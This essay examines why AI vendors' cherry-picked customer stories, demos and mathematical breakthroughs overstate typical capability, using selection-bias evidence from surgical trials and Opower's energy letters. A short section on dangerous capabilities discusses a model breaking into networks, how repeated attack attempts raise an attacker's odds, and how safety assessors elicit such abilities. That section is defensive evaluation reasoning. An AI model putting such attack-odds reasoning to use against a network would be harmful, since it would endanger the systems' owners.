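# Cherry-picked showcase deployments as evidence of AI capability

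## What a showcase deployment is and what is inferred from it

A showcase deployment is a use of an AI system that its vendor selects and publicises as a success, often with a well-known user or customer. Vendors publish these accounts alongside their models' scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The accounts reach many people who would never read a benchmark table, including managers deciding what to buy, journalists, and officials trying to work out what the technology can do. Each account concerns one firm, one scientist or one run of a model, but readers mostly want to know what would happen if they, or people like them, used the same system. Predicting that from a single account requires several assumptions, which vendors rarely state.

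### Customer stories, expert case studies and demonstrations

The customer story, a page on the vendor's website about a single client, follows the most fixed pattern. It usually has the result in the headline and a button near the top to contact sales. In April 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was listing stories under headlines such as "AirOps doubles team productivity and ships agents in weeks with Claude". Some vendors link to their stories from a page of client logos. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a page with links to stories about some two dozen firms, including Moderna, PayPal and T-Mobile, where it also says that more than 1 million businesses "are achieving meaningful results" with its products.

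In a collection of expert case studies, scientists or engineers describe problems the system helped them with, in enough technical detail that a trained reader can check some of it. OpenAI's case studies of scientists working with its GPT-5 model are a prominent example. Anthropic's guide to code migration (moving a working program to a new language) also contains case studies. The guide reports that individual Anthropic developers migrated 10 code packages in a month, and it describes two of these migrations. One of them, the migration of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, produced a million lines of new code in under two weeks. The total of 10 is more useful than the numbers most showcases give, but it includes only finished migrations, and developers may have started more.

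A public demonstration lets people watch a model do a task, which a customer story cannot. When Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it posted a time-lapse of the model playing the video game Pokémon FireRed from beginning to end using only screenshots. Earlier Claude models had struggled with the game even with extra helper tools. The time-lapse shows only one run, however.

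Launch announcements often mix the forms. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it put customer quotations next to accounts of its own teams. In these accounts, staff turned three hours of multicamera footage into a promotional video, and engineers used the model to find a memory problem that was slowing down a test environment. Their fix cut the delay 25-fold but raised peak memory use by roughly 30%.

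### One customer story in detail

Anthropic, the vendor, published *Advantage Solutions gives frontline managers 70,000 hours back with Claude* on its site in 2026. Advantage Solutions is a North American company whose 60,000 frontline workers hand out free samples in grocery stores and restock shelves overnight. The 70,000 hours come from one task, a check of supplies and compliance items that takes an event manager 20 to 30 minutes each shift with paper and highlighters. Advantage is building a tool, partly with Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code, to do the check from a photograph of the sample cart, and projects that it will free more than 70,000 hours a year.

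The headline reports the saving as already achieved, although the company has not finished the software meant to produce it. Lower down, the wording changes to "on track to", and then a senior executive says the time "is now going back to our teammates". A hurried reader could come away with any of these three versions. Elsewhere on the page, Anthropic reports that Advantage manages roughly 70 million labour hours a year, so the projected saving is a tenth of one per cent of that total.

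The story gives more detail on other points. The pilot had 150 participants and began with the executives. A consultancy, Tenex, did the initial review and helped design the training. One finance director said he had already cut the work on each forecast from about ten hours to under 30 minutes, whereas the headline saving has not yet happened.

But there is no measured baseline, meaning a record of how long the paper checks took on a sample of shifts, and no error rate for the photo tool. Staff came up with more than 100 uses for AI, but the page doesn't show how many of them worked. It also leaves out who is writing the compliance software and with how much outside help, how many other customers ran a similar pilot, and what they got out of it.

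Missing baselines are common enough that vendors sometimes fill the gap with a guess. In Anthropic's *How Satispay's engineers write 75% of their code with Claude*, an Italian payments firm modernised a core service "10x faster", and the comparison is between an estimate of four weeks and an actual time of under four days. Nobody did the work the slow way. (Four weeks divided by four days is also seven, so the tenfold figure needs "under four days" to mean under three.)

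### Populations, denominators and selection

These stories leave out what survey statisticians call the target population and the sampling frame. The target population is all the users, sites or tasks someone wants to draw a conclusion about. For a hospital manager, it might be all hospitals of a similar size. The sampling frame is the list from which a researcher draws a sample of that population, such as a vendor's list of its hospital customers.

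*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) compared how three groups use Codex, OpenAI's tool for handing multi-step tasks to an AI: people with personal accounts, people with accounts through an organisation, and OpenAI's own workers. Use was nearly universal among OpenAI's workers, but lower and more uneven in the other two groups. A showcase from OpenAI's own offices, like the video edit above, therefore comes from a place where almost everyone already works with the tool, which makes it weaker evidence of what ordinary companies would do with it.

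The sampling frame is a more practical obstacle because the vendors hold it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that "a handful of labs" hold the data on real use, and describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies and Anthropic collected the data for them. This gives outsiders a way to study real use, but the vendor still decides which of them can do so.

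The denominator is the number of attempts or deployments, including failures, from which the reported successes come. Two dozen stories against a million business customers is about one firm in 40,000, and even the million is a count of customers rather than of the projects they tried. Vendors sometimes supply a proper denominator. In its Fable 5 announcement, Anthropic reported that its protein designers, working with the sister model Mythos 5, got strong drug candidates for nine of 14 targets. That is a success rate of 64% on a small set of targets that the company chose.

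Selection bias arises when a case's chance of entering the sample is correlated with the outcome being measured. In site selection bias, the sites that someone studies or publicises are also the sites where the system works unusually well. Reporting bias arises afterwards, when successes are more likely than failures to become public, or the reverse. Both can occur without dishonesty. In an analysis of what users told it about AI and their work, Anthropic cautioned that its respondents might be more likely than the average user to report productivity gains. About 3% reported negative or neutral effects, and 42% gave no clear indication.

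A vendor can also study its customers without selecting for success. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic researchers conducted 66 interviews at 58 firms that use Claude. According to Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026), they chose the firms for variety and did not present them as representative. They also reported failures, Faisal writes, including experts who resisted the technology and tasks that AI did not speed up. The study is much better evidence about ordinary experience than a customer story, but it covered only current customers, so companies that tried Claude and gave it up would not appear.

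### Ability, reliability and help

Showcases also tend to obscure the differences between whether a system can do a task, how reliably it does it, and how much it helps. If Advantage's photo tool has correctly checked one cart from one photograph, then it can do the task. Measuring its reliability takes many photographs, and how much it helps depends on what the managers would have done without it.

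Researchers use "reliability" in a rather strict sense. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines it as giving similar results under identical conditions, and splits it into consistency of outcome, of the path taken, and of cost. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) separates reliability from robustness, which is success when conditions change. Giving the tool the same photograph twice would test its reliability, while giving it a badly lit photograph from another store would test its robustness. An agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent under the strict definition, so a buyer also needs to know the success rate.

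What a model can do and how often it succeeds can differ widely, even on a single product page. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model released in November 2026, describes a system that "can run ambiguous engineering work for days". The same page reports that the model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, compared with 17.9% for its predecessor. These statements are compatible because the first is about what has happened in the company's testing, while the second is about how often the model succeeds on a fixed set of different jobs.

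Help is the hardest of the three to establish because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the AI. A photo tool that is right 95% of the time might save a manager no work if its errors matter enough that the manager has to recheck every cart.

### The argument behind a showcase

With these terms in place, the reasoning that carries a reader from one success to a general expectation looks like this:

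1. The result happened as described.
2. The AI system, and not the user or the vendor's staff, was responsible for it.
3. Nobody picked the case for its outcome.
4. The site and the user resemble the target population.

Therefore, users elsewhere can expect similar results.

The best-known example from the Fable 5 launch shows how much the inference depends on each premise. Anthropic wrote that the payments company Stripe had used the model on a 50-million-line codebase, and that in a day it carried out a "codebase-wide migration" that would have taken a team more than two months by hand.

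Whether the result happened as described depends partly on which description one reads. Anthropic described a migration *within* a 50-million-line codebase, which could mean changing every line or replacing one outdated component wherever it occurs. Tom's Hardware retold this as the migration of the 50-million-line codebase itself, which may be a very different feat.

The announcement has almost no information about who was responsible. It omits who set up the task, how many times they tried, and who checked the output. The two months are again an estimate of work that nobody did. Anthropic openly introduced the customer comments further down the page as "a selection", and it had good reason to pick its lead example for its outcome as well.

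The remaining question is whether other firms resemble Stripe, a software company with early access to the model. Most firms are not software companies and do not have early access. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* suggests how much customers can differ. At what the company calls frontier firms, 19% of weekly users use "skills", its name for reusable sets of instructions, compared with 3% at typical firms. For plugins, which connect the AI to a company's tools and data, the figures are 21% and 9%. These figures measure use, not results, so they cannot show that typical firms get less out of the product, but they make it risky to assume that typical firms would get the same results.

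Which premises are needed depends on the conclusion. An existence claim, that a system has done a thing at least once and so can do it under some conditions, requires only the first two. If the Stripe migration happened and the model did it, then a model can do such a migration, even if Anthropic went through a thousand disappointing trials to find it. If Stripe's engineers did much of the work, the example still supports an existence claim, but one about engineers working with the model. A typical-performance claim, that a system usually achieves a result for a stated population of users, sites or tasks, requires all four premises.

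A showcased firm's resemblance to the reader's own cannot replace the last two premises, because results also depend on luck. Suppose a hundred near-identical firms run the same pilot, their results vary by chance, and the vendor publishes the best one. That firm resembles the other 99 in every respect anyone could list, but its result is still a bad forecast of theirs. Random selection is not enough either, since a case drawn at random from a population of elite users may predict little about an ordinary firm. Even a case that meets all four premises supports only a rough expectation, because it is one case and results vary.

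### Selection is not fabrication

In the July 2024 essay *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, Chan judged that outright fraud in model announcements is rare and that specific claims about benchmark scores are "almost always correct", but that headline claims often mislead. One of Chan's examples was OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI reported a score of 88.7% on a widely used test of academic knowledge, using a prompt that had the model reason step by step, and compared this with other models' scores without such a prompt. GPT-4o scored 87.2% when tested the same way as the others. OpenAI's caption disclosed the prompt for its own model, but a reader could easily miss that the other models were tested without one.

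Chan was writing about benchmarks, and about models that are long out of date. The same thing can happen with showcases, probably more easily, since a company may have a million customers to choose from but only dozens of benchmarks.

Suppose a vendor has 1,000 customers, and its system halves the time a task takes at 50 of them and changes nothing at the other 950. The vendor publishes 20 accurately measured stories, all from the successful 50. The average saving is 50% in the stories but 2.5% across all customers. A fact-checker would find no error in the stories, but a reader who took them as typical would be wrong. A second vendor whose system halves the time at all 1,000 customers could publish the same 20 stories, so the stories alone don't show how often a system works.

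## What a single verified success can prove

Suppose a vendor publishes results from only its 20 best customers, and one of them halved the time a task takes. If the measurement is right and the system produced the improvement, then the system can halve the time for that task, however the vendor chose which results to publish. A showcase is as good as any other evidence that a system can achieve a result in at least one case, provided outsiders can check that the result is real and that the system produced it.

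This defence works best in mathematics, because a competent reader can check a proof without seeing the vendor's records or trusting its staff.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a plane. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. If the grid spacing is one fifth of a unit instead, each point away from the edge has 12 others at distance one rather than four, because 3² + 4² = 5² makes some diagonal steps one unit long. Erdős showed that well-chosen grids give about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. This number grows only slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, and most experts believed him.

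OpenAI (2026) announced on May 20 that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The model's construction generalises the square grid, whose points can be treated as Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi with a and b whole. The model replaced these with larger number systems, whose members form a regular lattice in many dimensions, and projected part of that lattice onto the plane. As the number systems grow, the number of steps with length exactly one grows quickly enough to beat any square grid. For infinitely many values of n, the construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton later showed that δ can be 0.014.

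Nine mathematicians went through the argument, and *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the proof and their reactions to it. They write that the model produced the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then improved the exposition with the help of Codex. One of the nine, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, would have recommended the disproof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation". According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026), Anthropic reported days later that its Claude Mythos model had independently found a slightly weaker disproof.

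OpenAI selected this case for its outcome. It had run the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and it announced the one that made news. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, warned that the result does not show all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. She is right, and those failures matter to anyone estimating how often these models succeed. But failed proofs of other theorems, however many there are, do not make this proof less valid.

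### Two larger results

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given point can differ from a standard estimate. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a formal language in which a small program checks every step. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) points out that no human has read all of it.

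The people who maintain Lean and its main library certified the proof a day later. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they checked:

- The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles.
- The theorem at the end of the code is exactly that statement.
- Several independently written checkers accept the proof.

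Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check on university servers in which all 175,187 files compiled and a second checking program found no errors. People still have to judge whether the formal statement expresses the intended claim, since a machine can confirm only that the code proves the statement as written. Liu writes that after OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which covered an easier version of a famous problem, mathematicians disputed whether the formal statement matched the informal one.

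In papers dated December 4, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any smooth space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously must also match it smoothly. One counterexample is enough to refute the conjecture, and GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one. The papers also argue that there are infinitely many counterexamples, but the proof Lean checked covers only one. They also contain a second route to the disproof, which did not yet have a Lean proof, according to Morrison's *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026).

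These results prove that AI can solve major open problems. Disputing that requires finding an error in the mathematics or showing that the ideas came from elsewhere. Pointing out that OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to announce, or that they profit from the publicity, doesn't weaken the claim.

### Where selection gets back in

The argument assumes the check is close to perfect. Suppose referees wrongly accept one bad proof in 100. A vendor that submits one bad proof will probably be caught, but a vendor that submits 4,000 can expect about 40 to be accepted, and it can publish those. The more attempts a vendor makes, the stricter the check has to be.

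Liu writes that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems, with about half of the manuscripts unverified at release. Within days it had withdrawn three because of a sign error and revised 14. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* summarises the Leiden Declaration, a statement of principles by mathematicians that warns about plausible "proofs" that are hard to tell from correct ones. Machine checking mostly removes this worry, but few customers of an AI company do work that a machine can check so thoroughly.

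A single success can also come from luck. If 1,024 people answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, on average one of them gets all ten right. A vendor could truthfully publish that person's record, but it wouldn't be evidence of ability. A single output can prove capability only if guessing would not produce it in any feasible number of tries, which is true of a long valid proof but not of a correct stock tip.

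A proof checker also cannot establish who had the ideas. When OpenAI released ten results in August 2026, all with Lean certificates, researchers in the field raised the possibility that key ideas had come from their own unpublished work, according to Liu. If so, the theorems would still be correct, but the results might show only that the model can complete a proof from someone's unpublished idea, not that it can find the proof itself.

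### Why failures prove less than successes

In a 2020 discussion of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, the writer Gwern Branwen pointed out that sampling from a model can prove that it has some knowledge, but can't prove that the knowledge is missing. A failure may be due to a bad prompt or too few tries.

The Riemann hypothesis is a good example. In August 2026, Anthropic set Claude to work on it with very little human help. Scientific American reported that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed, with 60 subordinate agents vetting them, and that the mathematician James Maynard saw no way for any of these approaches to reach the actual hypothesis. Claude produced a related new result but "couldn't resolve the Riemann hypothesis itself", as Anthropic put it. Maynard may well have been right about those approaches, but three months later a different one worked, this time with Alpöge directing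 the work.

Bent Flyvbjerg's *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (2006) makes a related argument that one well-chosen case, which he calls a critical case, can support a general conclusion. In one of his examples, a clinic wanted to know whether organic solvents damage workers' brains. It chose a single workplace that followed all the safety rules rather than a sample of workplaces. If workers there had brain damage, workers at careless firms very likely did too.

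Customer stories usually feature easy cases instead. Even a mediocre system ought to do well at a well-staffed firm with early access, so success there is weak evidence about harder sites, though failure would be much more informative. A famous unsolved problem is closer to the solvent case, particularly if people singled it out before anyone solved it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who argues that after the earlier results one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving the famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but that people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign for decades.

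Flyvbjerg's reasoning also depends on an agreed order of difficulty, so that success on a hard case implies success on easier ones. But AI systems don't find the same things hard as people do. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* argues that the unit distance problem suited a model that had very broad knowledge and would keep working through unpromising approaches.

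There is also a philosophical objection to counting one success as a capability. In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin propose, roughly, that a model can do something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it tried. On that account, a model that solves a problem once in 20 attempts arguably lacks the capability to solve it.

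Much of this disagreement comes from not specifying which system has the capability. A model that succeeds once in 20 attempts does not reliably solve the problem on its own, but a system that gives the model 60 attempts and uses a program to recognise a correct answer nearly always does.

### Succeeding once and succeeding reliably

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and suppose that the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with chance (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chance that every attempt succeeds is p^k. For 60 attempts this gives:

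| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 60 | Success in all 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.4% | about 1 in 10^78 |
| 50% | over 99.99% | about 1 in 10^18 |
| 90% | over 99.99% | 0.18% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 55% |

A vendor could almost certainly publish a success from any of these systems. A reader who learns only that at least one of the 60 attempts worked can hardly tell the systems apart, even though the one in the first row usually fails and the one in the last row almost never does.

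Independence is a strong assumption. A model might score 5% on a set of problems because it always solves one problem in 20 and never solves the others. Sixty more tries at one of the others would then achieve nothing. To find out whether this is the case, someone has to run the same problem repeatedly. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) treats a success on any run as evidence that the model has at least one correct path to the answer, and uses the spread across runs to estimate the model's reliability.

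Extra attempts also help much less when the user can't recognise a correct answer. At a success rate of p = 0.05 per attempt, 60 attempts produce about three correct answers, but the user may not be able to tell which ones they are.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, measured agents' consistency and robustness, how predictable their failures are, and how much harm those failures do. It tested 14 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. That was in early 2026, and newer models may do better. But the finding shows that capability and reliability can improve at different rates, so a more impressive best result is not by itself a reason to expect fewer failures.

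### Which number matters

A mathematical proof only has to be found once to have its full value. If Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, it would not need to do so again, and earlier failed attempts would have cost money but would not make the theorem any less true. The same applies to other things that people need to find only once and can check easily, such as a faster algorithm.

Whether a medical or customer-service tool is good enough to use depends on its failure rate. A customer-service agent that handles 1,000 refund requests a day and gets 95% of them right makes 50 mistakes a day. If a vendor reports that its system spotted a tumour that three specialists had missed, a hospital learns that the system can do that. Before buying it, the hospital also needs to know how many tumours the system misses and how many healthy patients it sends for biopsies, because each patient gets one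 answer, not the best of many.

With dangerous capabilities, the average can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose a model breaks into a company's network in one attempt out of 20. A 5% success rate may make it sound fairly harmless, but an attacker who can try 60 times without risk of being caught gets in about 95% of the time. If each attempt carries a 10% chance that the defenders catch the attacker and end the attack, the chance of getting in drops to one in three, which is still far more than 5%.

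A safety assessor should want to test a model under conditions close to those of a showcase, with the best prompts, good tools, a large budget and expert help. Researchers call this elicitation. A success under those conditions proves that the danger exists, while a failure is reassuring only if the assessors tried about as hard as a capable attacker would. Assessors can easily try too little. Understanding AI reports that soon after OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Xiao Ma found that GPT-5.5 could also disprove the unit distance conjecture if given a small hint. GPT-5.5 was already generally available, but apparently nobody had noticed that it could do this.

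Average performance still matters for safety when the concern is accidents in ordinary use, but an assessor can't rule out misuse from an average.

### What an existence claim leaves open

Most obviously, a single success doesn't show how often a system succeeds. OpenAI later measured how often its models solved the unit distance problem with different amounts of computation. By Understanding AI's reading of the resulting chart, the internal model succeeded only half the time even with the most computation. That is a high rate for a problem that had stood for 80 years, but OpenAI already knew the model could solve this problem, so the rate across open problems is presumably much lower. A Google DeepMind agent solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

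DeepMind put the cost at a few hundred dollars per problem. If that means per problem attempted, each solved problem cost about 39 times as much, which is probably more than $10,000. Taking more samples per problem can also make a better result expensive. In an older example, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* compared two settings of the model on 100 private puzzles. Going from six samples per puzzle to 1,024 raised the score from 75.7% to 87.5%, and the cost per puzzle from $26 to $4,560. A headline with only the higher score would have left out the cost and the much cheaper result, both of which a buyer needed to know.

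A success may also depend on human help that is hard to measure. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) recounts that Alpöge started the Riemann search in a simpler setting and steered it towards one where two ideas might combine, and that he says Claude made a key suggestion near the end. The proof therefore shows what Claude can do with a specialist who knows the problem well, but not that Claude could have done it alone or with an amateur. Even a little help can matter. Gowers points out that "look for a counterexample" is about the shortest hint one could give, yet it would have been very valuable on the unit distance problem, because almost everyone thought the conjecture was true.

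Transfer to other tasks is the hardest to judge. OpenAI argued that a model that can keep a complicated argument coherent and connect distant ideas will also be useful in biology, engineering and medicine. That is plausible, and by December the mathematical results covered enough different fields that a single lucky match between model and problem can't explain them. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to generalise to anything "you can definitely test". But much paid work has no definite test, or has one only after mistakes have caused harm. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in the same month as the Riemann proof, still failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

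## Choosing the site: why early and excellent sites overstate the effect

In a carotid endarterectomy, a surgeon opens an artery in the neck and removes the deposits that narrow it. The operation can prevent a stroke, but it can also cause one or kill the patient, so its value depends on how well the surgeon does it. Two large trials in the 1990s found that it worked, NASCET in patients who had already had symptoms and ACAS in patients who had not.

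Both trials admitted only hospitals and surgeons with experience of the operation and low death rates. Within 30 days of surgery, 0.6% of patients died in NASCET and 0.1% in ACAS. After the results came out, use of the operation nearly doubled, and much of that surgery took place in hospitals that would not have qualified for either trial.

### What happened outside the trials

Wennberg and colleagues (1998), in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, checked the death rate among all 113,300 patients who had the operation at non-federal hospitals in 1992 and 1993 under Medicare, the American public insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65. They separated the hospitals that had taken part in the trials from those that had not, and grouped the non-trial hospitals by how often they did the operation.

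| Patients | Deaths within 30 days |
|---|---|
| ACAS trial | 0.1% |
| NASCET trial | 0.6% |
| Medicare, 86 trial hospitals | 1.4% |
| Medicare, other hospitals, high volume | 1.7% |
| Medicare, other hospitals, average volume | 1.9% |
| Medicare, other hospitals, low volume | 2.5% |

A Medicare patient at a low-volume hospital was about four times as likely to die as a patient in NASCET. Some of that difference must come from the patients, because the trials selected patients as well as surgeons, and Medicare patients were probably older and sicker.

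The comparison between hospitals is cleaner, because every hospital in it was treating Medicare patients. Before adjustment, the death rate at trial hospitals was 18% lower than at high-volume non-trial hospitals, 26% lower than at average-volume ones and 44% lower than at low-volume ones. After Wennberg and colleagues adjusted for the differences they could, the reductions were 15%, 25% and 43%, so those differences explain little of the gap. Differences that nobody recorded might explain more. The 15% reduction is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 31%.

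The gap between the trials and ordinary patients at the same hospitals is harder to interpret. It is at least 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points between trial hospitals and busy outside ones. Patient differences may account for much of it. But the surgeons may have differed too, since a hospital could presumably join a trial with its best surgeons, while the Medicare figure covers everyone who operated there. *Hospital and surgeon determinants of carotid endarterectomy outcomes*, a later study, found that low-volume surgeons in low-volume hospitals had 3.5 times the risk of a bad outcome as high-volume surgeons in high-volume hospitals. Past participation in a trial also predicted better results.

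These differences were large enough to change the medical advice. *Who Should Operate in Carotid Disease?* (Perry, 2000) cites an estimate that surgeons must operate on nearly 50 patients without symptoms to prevent one stroke over three years. At the ACAS death rate, 50 operations would cause 0.05 deaths. At the low-volume hospitals' rate, they would cause 1.25, or about one death for each stroke prevented. This calculation is rough because the Medicare figures also include patients with symptoms, who may face a higher risk. For patients with symptoms and a severely narrowed artery, fewer than eight operations prevent a stroke, so surgery is still beneficial even at the low-volume hospitals' death rate of 2.5%.

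Patients could have avoided the problem by going to the best surgeons, but Perry reports no evidence that doctors were referring patients to them. In one national survey, only 19% of referring physicians had performance data for their local surgeons and hospitals.

The trials were testing whether the operation could work at all, so it made sense to use excellent surgeons. But it was a mistake to use the results to predict death rates for other surgeons' patients. When a company showcases its product at a leading hospital or software firm, people can make the same mistake by expecting similar results elsewhere.

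### 111 trials of the same letter

The carotid studies compare hospitals that differ in many ways. Measuring site selection bias properly requires well-run tests of the same treatment at many sites. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) uses such tests of a programme run by Opower, an American company that sends people letters about their electricity use.

The two-page letter compares a household's energy use with that of its 100 nearest neighbours in similar-sized homes and gives tips for saving energy. Electricity companies pay Opower to send it, and at nearly every site Opower randomly chose which households would get the letter and which would serve as a control group. By February 2013, Opower had started 111 such trials at 58 companies, covering 8.6 million households, about one in 12 in the United States.

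Allcott asked how well someone with detailed data from the first ten sites could have predicted the effect at the other 101. This should have been fairly easy, because the first ten sites included 508,000 households spread around the country, and the letter hardly varied from place to place.

In the first ten trials, the letters cut electricity use by about 1.7%. Allcott used these results to predict savings at the later sites, adjusting for differences between the early and later households, such as whether they had electric heating or a pool. One method assumed that the effect changes linearly with each characteristic, and it predicted savings of about 1.9%. The other gave more weight to early households that resembled the later ones, and it predicted about 1.7%. The actual average at the later sites was 1.26%.

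The predictions were therefore too high by 0.66 and 0.41 percentage points, or between a third and a half of the true effect. For a national programme, errors of that size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

The straight-line adjustment made the forecast worse. Homes with electric heating had saved more in the early trials and were three times as common at the later sites, so the adjustment raised the predicted savings. But homes at the later sites saved less, for reasons that were not in the household data. When Allcott predicted the savings at each of the 101 sites separately, the predictions had no correlation with the results.

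### Why the early sites did better

Part of the decline happened within electricity companies. Many began with their heaviest users, who had more electricity to save and compared unfavourably with their neighbours. If the letters worked, the company extended the programme to other customers. On average, each new site at the same company did 0.091 percentage points worse than the one before, and much of that decline disappears after adjusting for household electricity use.

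The companies that joined early also had different customers. People in richer and more environmentalist areas responded more strongly to the letters, and companies in those areas were more likely to sign up. This pattern could arise without anyone picking sites for their expected results, because environmentalist customers encourage their electricity company to run conservation programmes and are also more likely to use less electricity after getting a letter.

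Ownership also mattered. Investor-owned companies usually have little reason to help customers buy less electricity, and many waited until the early trials had succeeded or state conservation rules had tightened. When they joined, their customers saved less. Allcott suggests those customers may be less engaged with their supplier and so less inclined to act on its letters.

Hardly any of the selection *between* companies was deliberate. Opower's founders began with personal contacts, called other companies that might be interested, and held talks with 50 to 100 companies to get their first ten clients. Neither the founders nor the clients knew much about where the letters would work best. An AI vendor can look at the results before choosing customer stories, which should produce a stronger bias than the one Allcott found.

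The first test also fits the pattern. Before Opower's programme began, researchers hung similar comparisons on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy California suburb. The effects were three to six times larger than even those at Opower's first ten sites.

### Why replication did not cure the bias

Ten successful trials are strong evidence that a programme worked at those ten sites. Even if the sites are in different parts of the country, whether the trials are good evidence about other sites depends on how the ten came to be included.

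In Allcott's model, each site s has an average effect τ_s, and D_s is 1 if the site is in the sample and 0 if it is in the target group, where someone wants to apply the results. Predicting from one site to another requires the two to have the same effect for similar people, which is rarely plausible. Predicting from many sites to many others requires only that the average of τ_s for similar people be the same in the sample (D_s = 1) as in the target group (D_s = 0), so individual sites can differ.

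Replication helps because accidental differences between sites tend to cancel out as the number of sites grows. But if the places that join early tend to have keener customers, averaging over more of them gives a more precise estimate of the effect on keen customers. All of the first 11 Opower sites had an effect of at least 1.34%, which would have given an observer good reason to expect similar effects elsewhere, but 67 of the next 100 sites fell below that figure.

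Differences between sites, such as income, environmentalism and ownership, explained just under a third of the decline over time. The rest remained unexplained, so Allcott could not promise an unbiased national forecast even with all 111 trials. Applying the trials' average to the whole country predicts savings of $1.80 billion in the first year, while adjusting for the known differences between electricity companies lowers the prediction to $1.45 billion. Choosing sites at random would have avoided the problem with far fewer trials.

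The trials can still be accurate for the sites they covered, even if those sites were unrepresentative. When Allcott tried cheaper methods without a control group, they gave substantially wrong answers even for the sites where they were used. Trial results borrowed from other sites were more accurate. A showcase can lack good measurement at each site or a fair choice of sites, and having one doesn't make up for lacking the other.

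### When selection runs the other way

Early or excellent sites can also understate an effect. Larger electricity companies were more likely to work with Opower, because the fixed costs mattered less to them, but their customers seem to have saved less. Allcott attributes this to larger companies tending to serve cities, where people are less likely to know their neighbours. Investor-owned companies were rare among Opower's early clients but later became more common among its clients than in the industry as a whole, which lowered the average savings.

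An organisation that is willing to try a new programme may already have several good ones, leaving less for the new one to improve. Allcott compared microfinance lenders that had hosted randomised trials with the others in a global database of 1,903 lenders. The hosts made smaller loans and appeared to have fewer borrowers at risk of default. A scheme to reduce defaults might therefore achieve more at an ordinary lender, which has more defaults to prevent.

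The same could be true of AI. A first-rate software firm may already have automated the work that an AI system would take over, while a disorganised firm could save a great deal if it managed to get the system running. Excellent sites gain more than average if the product needs their strengths, and less if it replaces them. Either way, a vendor looking for success stories won't publish a case study of an excellent firm that gained nothing.

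### How large the bias can be

The size of the bias follows from the definition of covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Let τ be the effect of a product at a site, and let D be 1 if the vendor showcases the site and 0 otherwise. Write E for an average over all sites. The average effect among the showcased sites is

E[τ | D = 1] = E[Dτ] / Pr(D = 1),

because multiplying by D removes every site that the vendor did not showcase, and dividing by Pr(D = 1), the share of sites showcased, turns what is left into an average over the showcases. The covariance of D and τ is

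Cov(D, τ) = E[Dτ] − Pr(D = 1) × E[τ].

Dividing this by Pr(D = 1) and substituting the first equation gives

E[τ | D = 1] − E[τ] = Cov(D, τ) / Pr(D = 1).

The left side is the bias, the showcase mean minus the population mean. It is zero if being showcased is uncorrelated with the effect, and negative if the vendor tends to showcase sites where the product has a smaller effect.

Suppose a vendor has 1,000 customers. Customers who save a lot of time are more likely to end up in a showcase, but most of them never do:

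| Time saved | Customers | Chance of being showcased | Expected showcases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| 10% | 300 | 1% | 3 |
| None | 600 | 0% | 0 |

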